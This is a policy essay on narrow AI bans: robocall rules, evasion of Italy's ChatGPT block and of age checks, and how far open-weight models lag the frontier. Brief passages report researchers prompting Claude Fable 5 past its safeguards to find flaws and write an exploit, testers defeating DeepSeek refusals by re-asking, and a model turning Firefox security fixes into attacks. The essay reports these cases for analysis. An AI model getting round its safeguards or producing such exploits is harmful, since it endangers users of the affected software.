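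There is less evidence that callers moved abroad than the political attention to foreign robocalls suggests. About 90% of all robocalls, legal and illegal, appear to start inside the United States, though a large share of the illegal ones, perhaps most, come from overseas. The industry's account of where calls originate is disputed. Commsrisk, an opinionated trade site, accuses the head of the industry's call-tracing group of misleading California legislators.

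Many of the foreign operations are also older than the AI ruling. In 2023 the FCC fined a network nearly $300 million. It had made billions of calls about car warranties and used foreign shell companies and call centres to evade lawsuits. In 2018 American courts sentenced people for call-centre scams based in India. These cases show that robocallers use foreign countries for protection, but not that any of them moved abroad because of a rule about AI voices.

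### France's rule for every sales call

On 11 August 2026, France began to require prior consent for sales calls to consumers, whether the caller is a person or a machine. Before that, people who didn't want such calls had to put their number on a list, which some call centres ignored. Companies can now be fined up to €375,000 per call and individuals up to €75,000, according to ABC News' *France bans unsolicited telemarketing calls, with hefty fines for violators* (2026). A company may still call people who have a contract with it about new offers.

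The table compares this rule with the TCPA and the American do-not-call list, for calls made without prior consent.

| Call | United States | France's 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| A person dials a stranger by hand to sell solar panels | Legal unless the number is on the do-not-call list | Illegal |
| An AI voice calls a stranger to sell solar panels | Illegal | Illegal |
| An AI voice asks a stranger for their vote | Illegal to a mobile, legal to a landline | Outside the rule |

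A caller in the United States can avoid the AI rule by hiring people, so the law partly just discourages automation. The French rule applies to human callers too, so the regulator doesn't have to prove that a voice was synthetic, which will get harder as the voices improve. However, the French rule doesn't cover political calls, the kind that caused the trouble in New Hampshire.

The new rule probably changed less for AI vendors than for call centres. EU law has required prior consent for marketing by automated calling systems "without human intervention" since 2002, and an AI agent that calls strangers by itself almost certainly counts as one. Britain kept this requirement after leaving the EU. These older laws come closer than France's to singling out AI calls, but they too allow the calls with consent.

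The rule also affects callers outside France through their French clients. Morocco's employment minister told lawmakers that up to 50,000 call-centre jobs were at risk. The French market has historically provided more than 80% of the Moroccan industry's revenue, though the head of the industry's trade federation said that pure telemarketing now makes up only 15% to 20% of its activity. France doesn't need to inspect call centres in Morocco if it can fine the companies in France that commission the calls. It has also fined a foreign caller directly, an Irish company that had to pay €6 million in 2025 for calling people on the old list.

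Before the ban, about three-quarters of people in France received at least one unsolicited sales call every week. It is too early to measure the ban's effect. Germany has had a similar ban since 2009, but its network regulator still received nearly 80,000 complaints about unlawful sales calls in 2021 and about 35,000 in 2023.

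## What users do when a service is blocked

When a government or vendor blocks an AI service, some users give up, some switch to another service, and some get around the block. How much this evasion matters depends on whom the ban protects.

### Who gains from getting around a ban

Italy's privacy regulator ordered the 2023 block on ChatGPT partly to protect users' data. People in Italy could still reach the chatbot through a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a visitor appear to be in another country. Those who did so gave up that protection, but the block still protected users who stayed away.

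Bans on AI sales calls and nudify tools protect the people who receive the calls or appear in the photographs. These people don't want to evade the bans, but they can't stop others from doing so. A few evaders can also do most of the harm. Suppose ten firms make a million unwanted calls a month, and one of them makes 900,000. If the other nine firms obey a new ban, the number of calls falls by only 10%.

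Enforcement also differs. Someone who receives an unlawful call has a reason to complain or sue, as does someone whose classmate has altered their photograph, if they find out. A user who bypasses a block for their own convenience is unlikely to report it.

Some orders are meant to protect both users and non-users. The Italian order also concerned OpenAI's use of personal data for training, which affected people who had never used ChatGPT. Blocking Italian visitors did not protect those people, because the model stayed the same and people in other countries could still use it.

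Most measurements of evasion come from blocks on services that people wanted for their own use. These measurements help show how well a block keeps people out, but not how much harm the people who still use the service do to others.

### Four weeks without ChatGPT in Italy

The economists Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) published the first estimate within three weeks of the block, in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*. They reported that Italian developers' output fell by about 50% in the first two working days. They tracked more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, in Italy, Austria and France. They subtracted the change in Austria and France from the change in Italy to avoid mistaking a slow week across Europe for an effect of the block.

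The 50% fall is in the chance that a developer published a release (a packaged version of a program for others to download) on a given day, not in the amount of code. Among developers who listed an employer or other organisation, that chance averaged 2.4%, and the block lowered it by 1.2 percentage points. The sample included roughly 960 such developers in Italy, so about 12 fewer of them published a release each day.

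Three other measures of activity showed no significant change in this group, and none of the four changed significantly among developers who listed no organisation. With eight comparisons, one can easily look significant by chance. The fall in releases had also disappeared by the next three working days.

The evidence that Italians looked for a way around the block is stronger. Kreitmeir and Raschky used other EU countries to estimate how often Italians would have searched for VPNs without the block. On Monday 3 April, the first working day of the block, searches were 52 points above that estimate on Google's index, which runs to 100. Over the week they averaged 21 points above it. The number of people using Tor bridges, unlisted entry points to a network that hides users' locations, rose by about 10%, while ordinary Tor use hardly changed. These figures cover everyone in Italy, not just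 programmers, and a search for a VPN doesn't show that the person then used one.

In their first paper, Kreitmeir and Raschky concluded that developers had probably lost two days to finding workarounds. They dropped the 50% figure from the paper that replaced it in 2024. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* covers more than 36,000 developers, adds Spain to the comparison and looks at four working days before the block and four after. Overall output did not change significantly, although fewer Italians closed issues, which are bug reports or feature requests.

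Less experienced developers, whose accounts dated from 2017 or later, were about 10% more likely to produce something on each of the first two working days, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT's wrong answers had been slowing these developers down, but acknowledge that the chatbot may just have distracted them.

*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. The study followed 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal for sixteen weeks and counted the projects they started, the code changes they saved and the changes they proposed to others. In Italy, this activity fell by 6.4% over the four weeks of the block and, in a separate estimate, by 8.7% in the first week. It fell by 15.2% among the quarter of users with the newest accounts, while more experienced users showed no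 significant change.

| Study | Countries compared with Italy | Period | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | Austria, France | Two working days before and two after | Half as likely to publish a release, but only among developers who listed an organisation |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | Austria, France, Spain | Four working days before and four after | No overall change in output; less experienced developers did more |
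| Bonabi and colleagues, 2025 | France, Portugal | Eight weeks before, four during and four after | 6.4% less activity; 15.2% less among the newest users |

### Why the Italian estimates disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from what each study counts. Releases are rare, so they can halve while everyday coding barely changes. The 2024 paper mostly measures whether a developer did anything on a given day, whereas Bonabi and colleagues count how much they did. A programmer who usually saves ten changes a day but saves only nine looks unaffected on the first measure and 10% less productive on the second.

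That can't be the whole explanation, because Kreitmeir and Raschky got broadly similar results when they counted amounts. The length of the study doesn't fully explain the difference either, because Bonabi and colleagues found a clear fall in the first week, which includes the same four working days in which the 2024 paper found no overall change. The choice of comparison countries and the definition of an inexperienced developer may matter, but nobody seems to have reconciled the results.

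If some Italians evaded the ban and kept using ChatGPT, all three studies understate the effect of losing it. Bonabi and colleagues tried to address this by analyzing the first week separately, assuming that few people would have adopted a VPN so soon. But searches for VPNs jumped on the first working day, which undermines that assumption.

The weekly estimates don't clearly show people adapting. Activity was about 8% lower in the first week, close to normal in the second and third, and about 7% lower again in the fourth. Workarounds might explain the recovery, but not the second fall.

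The researchers also disagree about what else Italians could use. Kreitmeir and Raschky write that the rival chatbots Claude and Bard remained accessible, while Bonabi and colleagues say that no general alternative was publicly available. Bonabi and colleagues are right about Bard, which Google did not launch in the EU until July. But Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which ran on an OpenAI model, and the coding assistant GitHub Copilot were still available in Italy. People who lost ChatGPT could therefore use OpenAI's technology through another product without evading the block.

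If many developers had switched to Copilot, activity should have fallen less in projects using the programming languages it supported. It fell by 5.2% in those projects and by 8.5% in projects using other languages. Bonabi and colleagues treat the two figures as similar and conclude that few people switched. However, switching would produce a difference in this direction, and the estimates are too imprecise to rule out that many people switched.

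Employers' rules may affect whether people get around a block more than technical skill does. The 2024 paper notes that many organisations prohibit VPNs and Tor on their devices and networks, so a block may work in the office but not at home. None of the studies could observe private company code, where such rules would have the most effect.

This happened four months after ChatGPT's launch. Programmers now hand whole tasks to AI agents, so a similar block would probably disrupt more work and give people a stronger reason to get around it.

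### ChatGPT in countries where OpenAI did not offer it

The Italian block lasted four weeks, but OpenAI has never offered ChatGPT in China, Russia or Iran. In *Where there's a will there's a way*, Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024) looked for signs of ChatGPT use in scientific papers from those countries. The restriction they studied came mainly from OpenAI's own list of supported countries, although China's government also restricted access.

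The researchers asked ChatGPT to polish abstracts that scientists had written before it existed, then trained a classifier to tell the originals from the polished versions. This was easier because early ChatGPT overused words such as "delve" and "intricate". In tests, the classifier correctly identified about 97% of biomedical abstracts and 94% of those from arXiv, a server used mainly for computer science, mathematics and physics.

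Bao and colleagues applied it to more than 300,000 preprints, which are papers posted before journal review. They estimated that authors had used ChatGPT on about 12.6% of abstracts by August 2023. The share was about 22% for preprints from China and 11% for those from countries with legal access. Use also varies by field. Liang et al. (2025), who used a different method based on word frequencies, estimated that authors had used language models to modify up to 22% of computer science papers but at most 9% of mathematics papers.

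The paper's abstract gives the gap between countries with and without access as 7.7%, as does the abstract of the later journal version, which the librarian Gary Price reproduced in *Where There's a Will There's a Way* (Price, 2025). The figure is almost certainly in percentage points, because it matches one of the paper's regressions on biomedical preprints, which classifies each preprint as using ChatGPT or not. In the main regressions, the gap is 7.9 points for biomedical preprints but only 2.2 points for arXiv.

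Those regressions run to March 2024, after Chinese companies had opened their own chatbots to the public. The August 2023 figures are better evidence of evasion, because Baidu's Ernie Bot was still limited to invited users for most of that month. In the first ten weeks after ChatGPT's launch, when it had no major public rival, Bao and colleagues found no significant gap. Many authors who posted preprints in those weeks had probably finished writing before they tried ChatGPT.

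Bao and colleagues also compared only Asian countries where English is not an official language, such as China and South Korea, and found that ChatGPT use was still about 2 points higher where OpenAI did not offer the service. They were testing the objection that Chinese scientists need more help with English than scientists in Britain or the United States, and so might have used ChatGPT even more if OpenAI had let them.

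The test only weakens the objection. More than 80% of the preprints from countries without access came from China, so the test mostly compares China with its neighbours, whose scientists may face different pressure to publish. It can't show how much Chinese scientists would have used an unrestricted ChatGPT. The safer conclusion is that the restriction did not keep use low.

The classifier might also have mistaken the English of non-native speakers for ChatGPT's. In biomedical preprints from before ChatGPT's launch, it wrongly flagged about 2% in both groups of countries. On arXiv it made more such errors for countries with access, which would make the gap after the launch look smaller than it was. The study also looks only at abstracts, so it would miss the use of ChatGPT for programming or analysis, which may have been more common among scientists with legal access.

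Countries rank differently when AI use is measured in computer code. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to recognise AI-written Python functions (self-contained blocks of code). They estimated that by December 2024 AI wrote 30.1% of the Python functions that American developers contributed to public GitHub projects, compared with 15.4% in Russia and 11.7% in China.

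Daniotti and colleagues suggest that restrictions may limit AI-assisted coding more inside firms than among individuals. That would fit the Italian evidence about employers, but other explanations for the low share of AI-written code in China are at least as plausible. Many Chinese programmers use a rival site called Gitee, so those on GitHub may be unusual. By late 2024 they could also legally use capable Chinese models, so the low share doesn't show that they lacked access to AI. India also lagged at first, even though it had legal access to ChatGPT.

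### Identity and ownership checks

Early ChatGPT accounts required an internet address and a phone number from a supported country. Bao and colleagues describe a market that soon supplied both, along with ready-made accounts and services that relayed requests. Developers have since tried to make this harder by checking who the customer is as well as where the request comes from.

In April 2025 OpenAI introduced an identity check for organisations that wanted to build products on some of its most advanced models. The check required a government identity document from a supported country, and each document could verify only one organisation every 90 days. This stopped resellers from using one person's papers to create hundreds of fully verified accounts, but it also required honest customers to hand over sensitive documents.

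In September 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, barred any company more than half owned by businesses from unsupported countries, including China, wherever the company operated. It had found that businesses from those countries were getting access through subsidiaries registered elsewhere. Location checks would not catch these subsidiaries, because their staff may actually be in a supported country such as Singapore.

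These checks have not stopped all blocked users. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to exchange more than 16 million messages with Claude, partly through services that resell access. Anthropic has an interest in publicising the problem because it competes with these companies and favours tighter controls on China. Its figures also cover only the accounts it detected. Even so, the alleged evasion was organised and on a much larger scale than a scientist using AI to polish an abstract.

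Many ordinary customers can buy from another company. In June 2024, OpenAI told developers in China that it would cut off their remaining access. Within days, Alibaba, Baidu and other Chinese companies offered discounts or free help with switching. Developers who accepted were no longer evading OpenAI's restrictions, and OpenAI lost their business to a competitor.

### What happened after online age checks

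Laws that require pornography sites to check visitors' ages provide better evidence on where users go. Users face a similar choice under these laws and can comply, give up, disguise their location or find a site that ignores the law.

In *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (2025), Lang, Listyg and colleagues studied Google searches in American states that had passed age-verification laws for pornography sites. Three months after the laws took effect, searches for Pornhub, the largest site that complied, had fallen by 51% relative to what the researchers would have expected without the laws. In many states, Pornhub had complied by withdrawing. Searches for XVideos, the largest site that did not comply, rose by 48%, and searches for VPNs rose by 24%.

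These percentages start from different totals, so they don't show what share of Pornhub's visitors moved to XVideos. Search data also doesn't distinguish adults from children. If most people who switched were adults who didn't want to upload an identity document, the laws could still have kept many children away.

Britain began enforcing age checks on 25 July 2025. Similarweb estimated that Pornhub's British traffic fell by 47% in about two weeks. The estimate overstates the fall, because British visitors who use a VPN appear to be in another country. According to Ofcom, the number of daily VPN app users in Britain rose from about 650,000 before the checks to more than 1.4 million in mid-August, then fell to around 900,000 by November.

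The decline after August suggests that many people tried a VPN and then stopped using it. Some may have completed an age check, found a site that didn't require one, or lost interest. The Washington Post examined 90 of the most popular pornography sites in Britain that summer and found 14 that did not check ages, all of which had gained British visitors.

### Cost, delay and the next supplier

A block makes a service harder to use, even if the workaround is free. The user has to find the workaround, put up with a slower connection and accept that the vendor may close the account. A programmer who saves several hours a week with the service will do this, but someone who wanted a chatbot to suggest a recipe probably won't. Bao and colleagues point to research on digital piracy that similarly suggests restrictions put off casual users more than professional ones.

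Whether a block is good enough despite workarounds depends on who causes the harm. Robocallers are professionals and will pay for a workaround as a business expense. A pupil who wants to make a fake nude image of a classmate may be acting on impulse, and most of the audited nudify sites showed a result for free. Having to pay for a VPN and look for a new site would probably prevent some of these images, but no study has yet measured how many.

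Delay can also be useful when a regulator wants something from the vendor. The Italian regulator didn't need to keep everyone out to get changes from OpenAI. The company changed its service within a month of the order, although many Italians had been looking for ways around the block since the first working day.

Users who get around a block may end up with a worse supplier. A person who buys access through a reseller lets another company handle their messages, and a site that ignores age checks may also ignore rules about abusive images. Selective enforcement makes this more likely. If Pornhub follows the law and XVideos doesn't, visitors move from Pornhub to XVideos, which gives other sites a reason not to comply. A regulator that acts against the largest non-compliant sites at the same time removes much of that advantage and leaves users with fewer easy alternatives.

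## Whether narrow bans slow the spread of frontier capability

A country can nearly eliminate a banned use of AI while the underlying capability keeps spreading elsewhere. Whether the ban slows that spread depends on what is spreading: model files, products, or people's use of them.

### Files, products and use

Knowledge and model weights spread when researchers publish a method or a developer puts a model online. Access to products spreads when a company lets more people buy something built on the model, such as a calling agent that the solar-panel firm can rent by the minute. Use spreads when people use the product more, which in this case means more phone calls.

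A model's capability, where its vendor offers it, and where people use it can each change without the others. Italy's 2023 order against ChatGPT made it unavailable there for four weeks but did not change OpenAI's model. Scientists in China used ChatGPT even though OpenAI did not offer it there. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes East African farmers who point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis without a signal. The model is small enough to be stored on the phone, so ordering a vendor to shut down a server would not end that use.

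Narrow bans mostly restrict how AI is used and sometimes who can access it. Use can fall within a month, and a vendor can close accounts in an afternoon, but nobody can recall model weights that thousands of people have copied. Anyone who expects narrow bans to slow the spread of frontier capability has to explain how a fall in one use would affect the spread of those weights.

### An argument with four premises

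The argument that a narrow ban slows the spread of a capability needs all of these to be true:

1. The lawful supply of the banned use shrinks.
2. Suppliers outside the law's reach do not replace it.
3. The lost income or the legal risk changes what developers build or release.
4. No general-purpose or open-weight model already provides the ability.

A ban on one AI use makes that use rarer in the country if lawful vendors supply less of it and nobody else makes up the difference. That may be all the legislature wanted. To affect the technology itself, the ban must also change developers' decisions before the capability is available to everyone.

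### Supply at home and from abroad

Bans on a single AI use usually reduce its lawful supply. Amazon and Google don't offer face recognition on their doorbells in Illinois, Clearview AI stopped serving Canadian clients, and three nudify sites withdrew from Australia after a warning. The exceptions are vendors that regulators can't locate or fine.

A narrow ban does reduce the supply of one use. Amazon switched off Familiar Faces in Illinois but kept the face-recognition system and later launched it in Britain.

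Whether outside suppliers fill the gap left by a ban depends mostly on whether they need something inside the country. Robocallers need an American carrier, but anyone with a browser can open a website. People in Illinois who lost access to the therapy chatbot Ash could still use ChatGPT.

A ban could even help the technology spread if other suppliers replace the ones that leave. When OpenAI cut off developers in China in 2024, Alibaba and Baidu competed for its former customers. Those customers' payments then went to companies that train their own models and publish some of them for anyone to download. OpenAI's decision was not a narrow ban, but a ban that removes only law-abiding suppliers could have the same side effect.

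### What one ban takes from a developer

Suppose a developer earns €20 billion a year from a general AI model. It sells access to hundreds of vendors, some of whom use it for unsolicited sales calls, and one country bans those calls. All the figures in this example are invented. The developer's yearly loss is

loss = R × f × c × d

where R is its revenue (€20 billion), f is the share that comes from sales calls (0.5%), c is the banning country's share of that business (4%), and d is the part that really disappears (50%), because some callers will switch to calling people who have consented. The loss comes to €2 million, or 0.01% of revenue. The developer earns that much in about 53 minutes.

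If the developer loses a share x of its revenue and cuts its training budget by the same share, and that budget triples every year, it reaches any given budget −ln(1 − x) / ln 3 years later than it otherwise would.

| Case | Yearly loss | Share of revenue | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| One country with 4% of the business | €2 million | 0.01% | 48 minutes |
| A very large market with 25% of the business | €12.5 million | 0.06% | 5 hours |
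| Many countries together, with 80% | €40 million | 0.2% | 16 hours |
| The very large market bans a feature that earns 20% of revenue | €500 million | 2.5% | 8 days |
| The very large market bans the only use of a specialist developer's model (revenue €50 million) | €6.25 million | 12.5% | 6 weeks |
| Many countries ban that specialist's only use | €20 million | 40% | Nearly 6 months |

Even a ban by a large market or an alliance of countries has little effect on a developer of general models if the banned feature is a small part of its business. The loss becomes serious when the feature earns a large share of revenue or the product has no other use. A firm that trains a model only for cold calls might never train another if that use were banned. But such a firm is unlikely to be at the frontier, since frontier developers sell general models, and its failure would not stop them from adding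 the same ability.

Legal risk could matter more than lost sales. The EU's ban on nudify tools carries a maximum fine of 7% of worldwide turnover, which for this developer is €1.4 billion. Even a 1% yearly chance of that fine has an expected cost of €14 million, seven times the loss from the single country's ban on calls. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can reduce the risk with filters, possibly without changing the model itself.

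A developer that publishes weights can't rely on filters. It might train the ability out of the model, exclude Europe in the licence as Meta did with some Llama models, or withhold the weights. The third premise is most plausible for these developers, since any of the three choices would change what they release. Meta's example suggests they may prefer a licence clause, which does little to slow the model's spread. The nudify ban is too new to show whether any developer has withheld weights because of it.

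### How far open-weight models trail the frontier

The best open-weight model in December 2026 was about three months behind the best closed one on general ability. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag by finding the first day a publicly available closed model had reached each open model's score on an index of general ability. On 3 December, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

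This kind of lag grows by one day each day until someone publishes a better open model. Kimi's lag was 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November. Average lags are steadier. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, put the average for the most capable open models at four months between January and May 2026.

The gap is wider in hacking, which governments worry about more. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program, and had them attack simulated company networks. One attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, an open model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. On the 32-step attack, it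 got as far as a closed model nearly seven months older. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it used fewer networks than short tasks. For most of 2025, AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months.

Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reached a similar figure in October for the next version, GLM-5.3.

| Measured by | Ability | Open-weight model | Lag behind public closed models |
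|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Average of the leaders | 4 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Long attacks on simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Nearly 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Amazon Ergo | 6 months |

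These figures may understate how far open models lag behind closed ones. *How far behind are open models?*, which compared results on 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones, possibly because developers train on public tests, deliberately or not. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also judged GLM-5.2 less favourably, concluding that it probably had the strongest hacking abilities of any open-weight model at its release but was still well behind the best closed American models. The table also measures every lag from the day a closed model became public, when its developer may already have had it for months.

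However, AISI made little effort to draw out the open models' full capabilities, so it may have underestimated them slightly. It also found their safeguards easy to defeat. Testers got past DeepSeek V4-Pro's refusals by asking again.

Price is not much of an obstacle either. One attempt at a simulated network cost AISI about $85 with a closed Claude model. At advertised prices, AISI estimated $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, which got less far. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 experiment in which GLM-5.3 read security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. The same list includes a 2025 finding that models that can run on a home computer's graphics card match the frontier within a year.

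The fourth premise therefore fails for most of the uses governments have banned so far. Anyone can download software that clones a voice or recognises a face, and Mantzarlis found nudify sites that appeared to use an open-weight model. Legislatures also tend to act after a scandal, when the ability is no longer new. Eleven months passed between the outcry over Grok's images and the first day of the EU's ban, which is longer than any lag in the table.

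Hacking offers a rough test of whether narrow bans slow the spread of frontier capability. Breaking into other people's computers has been a crime in the United States since the 1980s and in Britain since 1990. These laws ban the act itself and carry prison sentences, and most rich countries have similar ones. Yet models' hacking abilities improved quickly, first in closed models and then in open ones. The test is imperfect because the same skills help people defend computers, which gave developers a large lawful market for them, but most other narrow bans also leave a large lawful market.

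### The case for narrow bans

A supporter of narrow bans can accept all of this and still want them, because a legislature that bans nudify tools wants fewer victims, and that doesn't require making the underlying image model scarce. A pupil who gives up when the first site refuses has done no harm, even though the technology is still available everywhere. The number of downloadable image models is therefore the wrong measure of whether the ban works.

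A duty to add safeguards can also change the model itself, and through the Brussels effect people in countries with no such law may get the safer version too. This can slow the spread of a narrow ability, such as undressing people in images, but not the general ability to draw people that it depends on.

A ban also makes it easier for intermediaries to act against a service. A payment firm that drops a lawful customer on moral grounds may face a complaint or a lawsuit, and its competitors may take the business. Once the service is illegal, the firm can cite the law as its reason for dropping the customer, and a regulator can ask why it still processes the payments. The European Commission questioned Apple, Google and Meta about nudify apps on the day the ban took effect.

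The supporters' most ambitious claim is that other countries will copy the law. If enough of them do, a vendor has fewer places to sell the feature, and the countries with a ban in the example together make up 80% of the market instead of 4%.

### Which laws other governments copied

Biometric privacy law spread slowly among US states. Illinois passed its law in 2008, Texas in 2009, and Washington State in 2017. Neither Texas nor Washington copied the strongest part of the Illinois law, which lets individuals sue.

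Bans on government face recognition spread faster. San Francisco barred its own departments from using it in 2019, and Oakland, Boston and Portland were among the cities that followed. Some governments later relaxed their restrictions. New Orleans banned police use in 2020 and loosened the ban two years later. In 2021 Virginia stopped local police from using face recognition without the legislature's approval, then dropped that requirement the next year. A vendor that had rebuilt its product for either place would have wasted some of the money it spent.

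Several governments have moved against nudification tools, but they have not all banned the same thing. Australia's government announced in September 2025 that it would restrict the tools, and Britain's announced a ban in December. Both announcements came before the Grok scandal and before the EU amended its AI Act, so neither country was copying the EU. The governments may simply have seen similar cases in their schools and reached similar conclusions.

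The US Take It Down Act of 2025 instead makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. It does not ban the tools used to generate the images. In 2024, South Korea made it a crime even to possess or watch sexual deepfakes.

Countries that condemn the same harm may impose different obligations on vendors. The operator of a nudify site that leaves the EU can still seek customers in countries where only publishing the images is illegal. The vendor of a general image generator has more reason to change its product everywhere, because blocking requests to undress people satisfies almost every version of the law.

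Even a prominent order may find few imitators. No other EU country blocked ChatGPT after Italy did in 2023.

### Limits on the developer

A narrow ban usually applies in the country where people use the model. A government can instead limit the company that trains the model. Fewer governments can do this, because most leading developers are in the United States or China, but such a limit can change what people everywhere can use.

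In June 2026 the US government did this to Anthropic. On 9 June the company had released the same underlying model under two names. According to *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Fable 5 was for everyone and passed some risky questions to a weaker model, while Mythos 5 was for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure companies and lacked some of those safeguards. Researchers at Amazon then reported a way to prompt Fable 5 into finding software flaws and, in one case, writing code to exploit one.

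The government responded with export controls on both models, and Anthropic suspended the models worldwide. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the controls lasted 19 days. The Commerce Department lifted them on 30 June, as *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026) also reported. Fable 5 returned with a new filter that, by Anthropic's count, blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary coding.

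One government's order took a frontier product away from customers in every country, and the version that returned was different for all of them. No other narrow ban described so far has had so large an effect so quickly. But the order could not affect models from other developers. In the same month, Z.ai released GLM-5.2, a weaker model that nobody could suspend.

Anthropic has kept the two versions separate. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Fable 5.2 is open to all users and has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos 5.2, which costs the same.

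Anthropic decides who qualifies for the withheld uses, based on who customers are and what they do. No law forbids those uses as such, so this is a company policy rather than a national ban. A hospital researcher and a teenager on the same street can get different answers from the same underlying model. Anthropic keeps the weights, while a restricted product spreads widely and only applicants the company has checked get access to the riskiest uses. This arrangement might appeal to a legislature that wants to forbid a use but keep the technology, although it works only while the weights stay private and the company keeps its promise.

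### The restrictions on code-breaking

The dispute over cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret, concerns knowledge more than products. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said jointly on 5 December that their researchers, testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new American standards designed to withstand quantum computers.

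The US National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and protects American ones, had been talking privately with the companies since the summer. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the administration asked them to pause their AI code-breaking work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China might steal it. VandeHei could not establish whether all of them did, but two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused. The Reuters story, published by The Jerusalem Post as *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, says that Google's research nearly stopped in November. One of the sources said that Anthropic had been holding back since October.

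Anthropic and OpenAI did not mention a pause in their statement. They said they had restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and decided not to publish their methods. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models, including the ones their own staff use, from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

An intelligence agency's request for a pause is not a national ban. As far as the public knows, no statute or formal order required the pause, and it restricted research inside a few companies before any customer could buy the result. The NSA is considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive work, give it the first look at important findings and limit what commercial users can do. Reuters could not determine whether these rules would be legally binding. A binding rule against using AI to find weaknesses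 in ciphers would be a narrow ban, but it would apply to the developer.

Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, objects to slowing the research (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). She accepts that companies should be careful about how they disclose weaknesses in systems people rely on, because defenders need time to fix them. But she argues that ciphers earn trust by surviving open attempts to break them, and that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the field, though it has no obvious bearing on this argument.

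The companies' account supports part of her objection. If two laboratories found weaknesses independently within months of each other, a third could probably do the same, so the pause is unlikely to contain the knowledge for long. A few months' delay may still be useful because it allows time to replace the affected cryptography. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought forward that replacement in their own systems to the first half of 2027. AISI similarly argues that open models' lag in hacking gives defenders time to prepare before everyone has today's best tools.

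In the 1990s the United States restricted the export of strong encryption programs, which many people already knew how to write, and it eventually gave up most of the controls. The current U.S. attempt to contain cryptography is more likely to work for a while because perhaps three companies have the results it covers.

Limits on developers are generally harder to scrutinize and challenge than narrow bans. People can read Article 5 and challenge a fine in court, as Clearview did. VandeHei writes that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knew and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. Outsiders can't judge those decisions, and a company that depends on the government's goodwill has little reason to contest them.

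### Regulating uses or regulating models

Scholars have long disagreed about which of these points of control governments should prefer. In *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for controlling uses. A model asked to write a persuasive email from a bank cannot tell whether the request comes from the bank or a fraudster, because the harm depends on facts outside the text. A developer told to prevent that harm must either refuse many honest customers or let the fraudster through. A model also cannot tell from the text alone whether someone has consented to a phone call.

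California's governor, Gavin Newsom, made a related argument in September 2024 when he vetoed a bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the most expensive models. He objected that the bill ignored whether anyone was using a model in a risky setting, and that smaller models might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed a lighter law that requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

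*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) argues for rules on the most capable models because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, it is hard to prevent every misuse of a model once people have it, and the model can spread quickly through publication or theft. A rule that applies only when someone misuses the model may come too late. The paper proposes safety standards, reporting duties that let regulators see what developers are building, and a way to enforce the standards. Its argument is strongest where a single misuse could do enormous damage, and weak for lesser harms such as nuisance calls.

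In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan (2025) suggest regulating the few companies that spend the most on AI research, rather than particular models or uses. They argue that a model's size is a poor guide to its danger and that a rule for every use would burden thousands of ordinary businesses. Such a rule could cover an unreleased model that finds weaknesses in ciphers, but it would not cover a nudify site run by two people.

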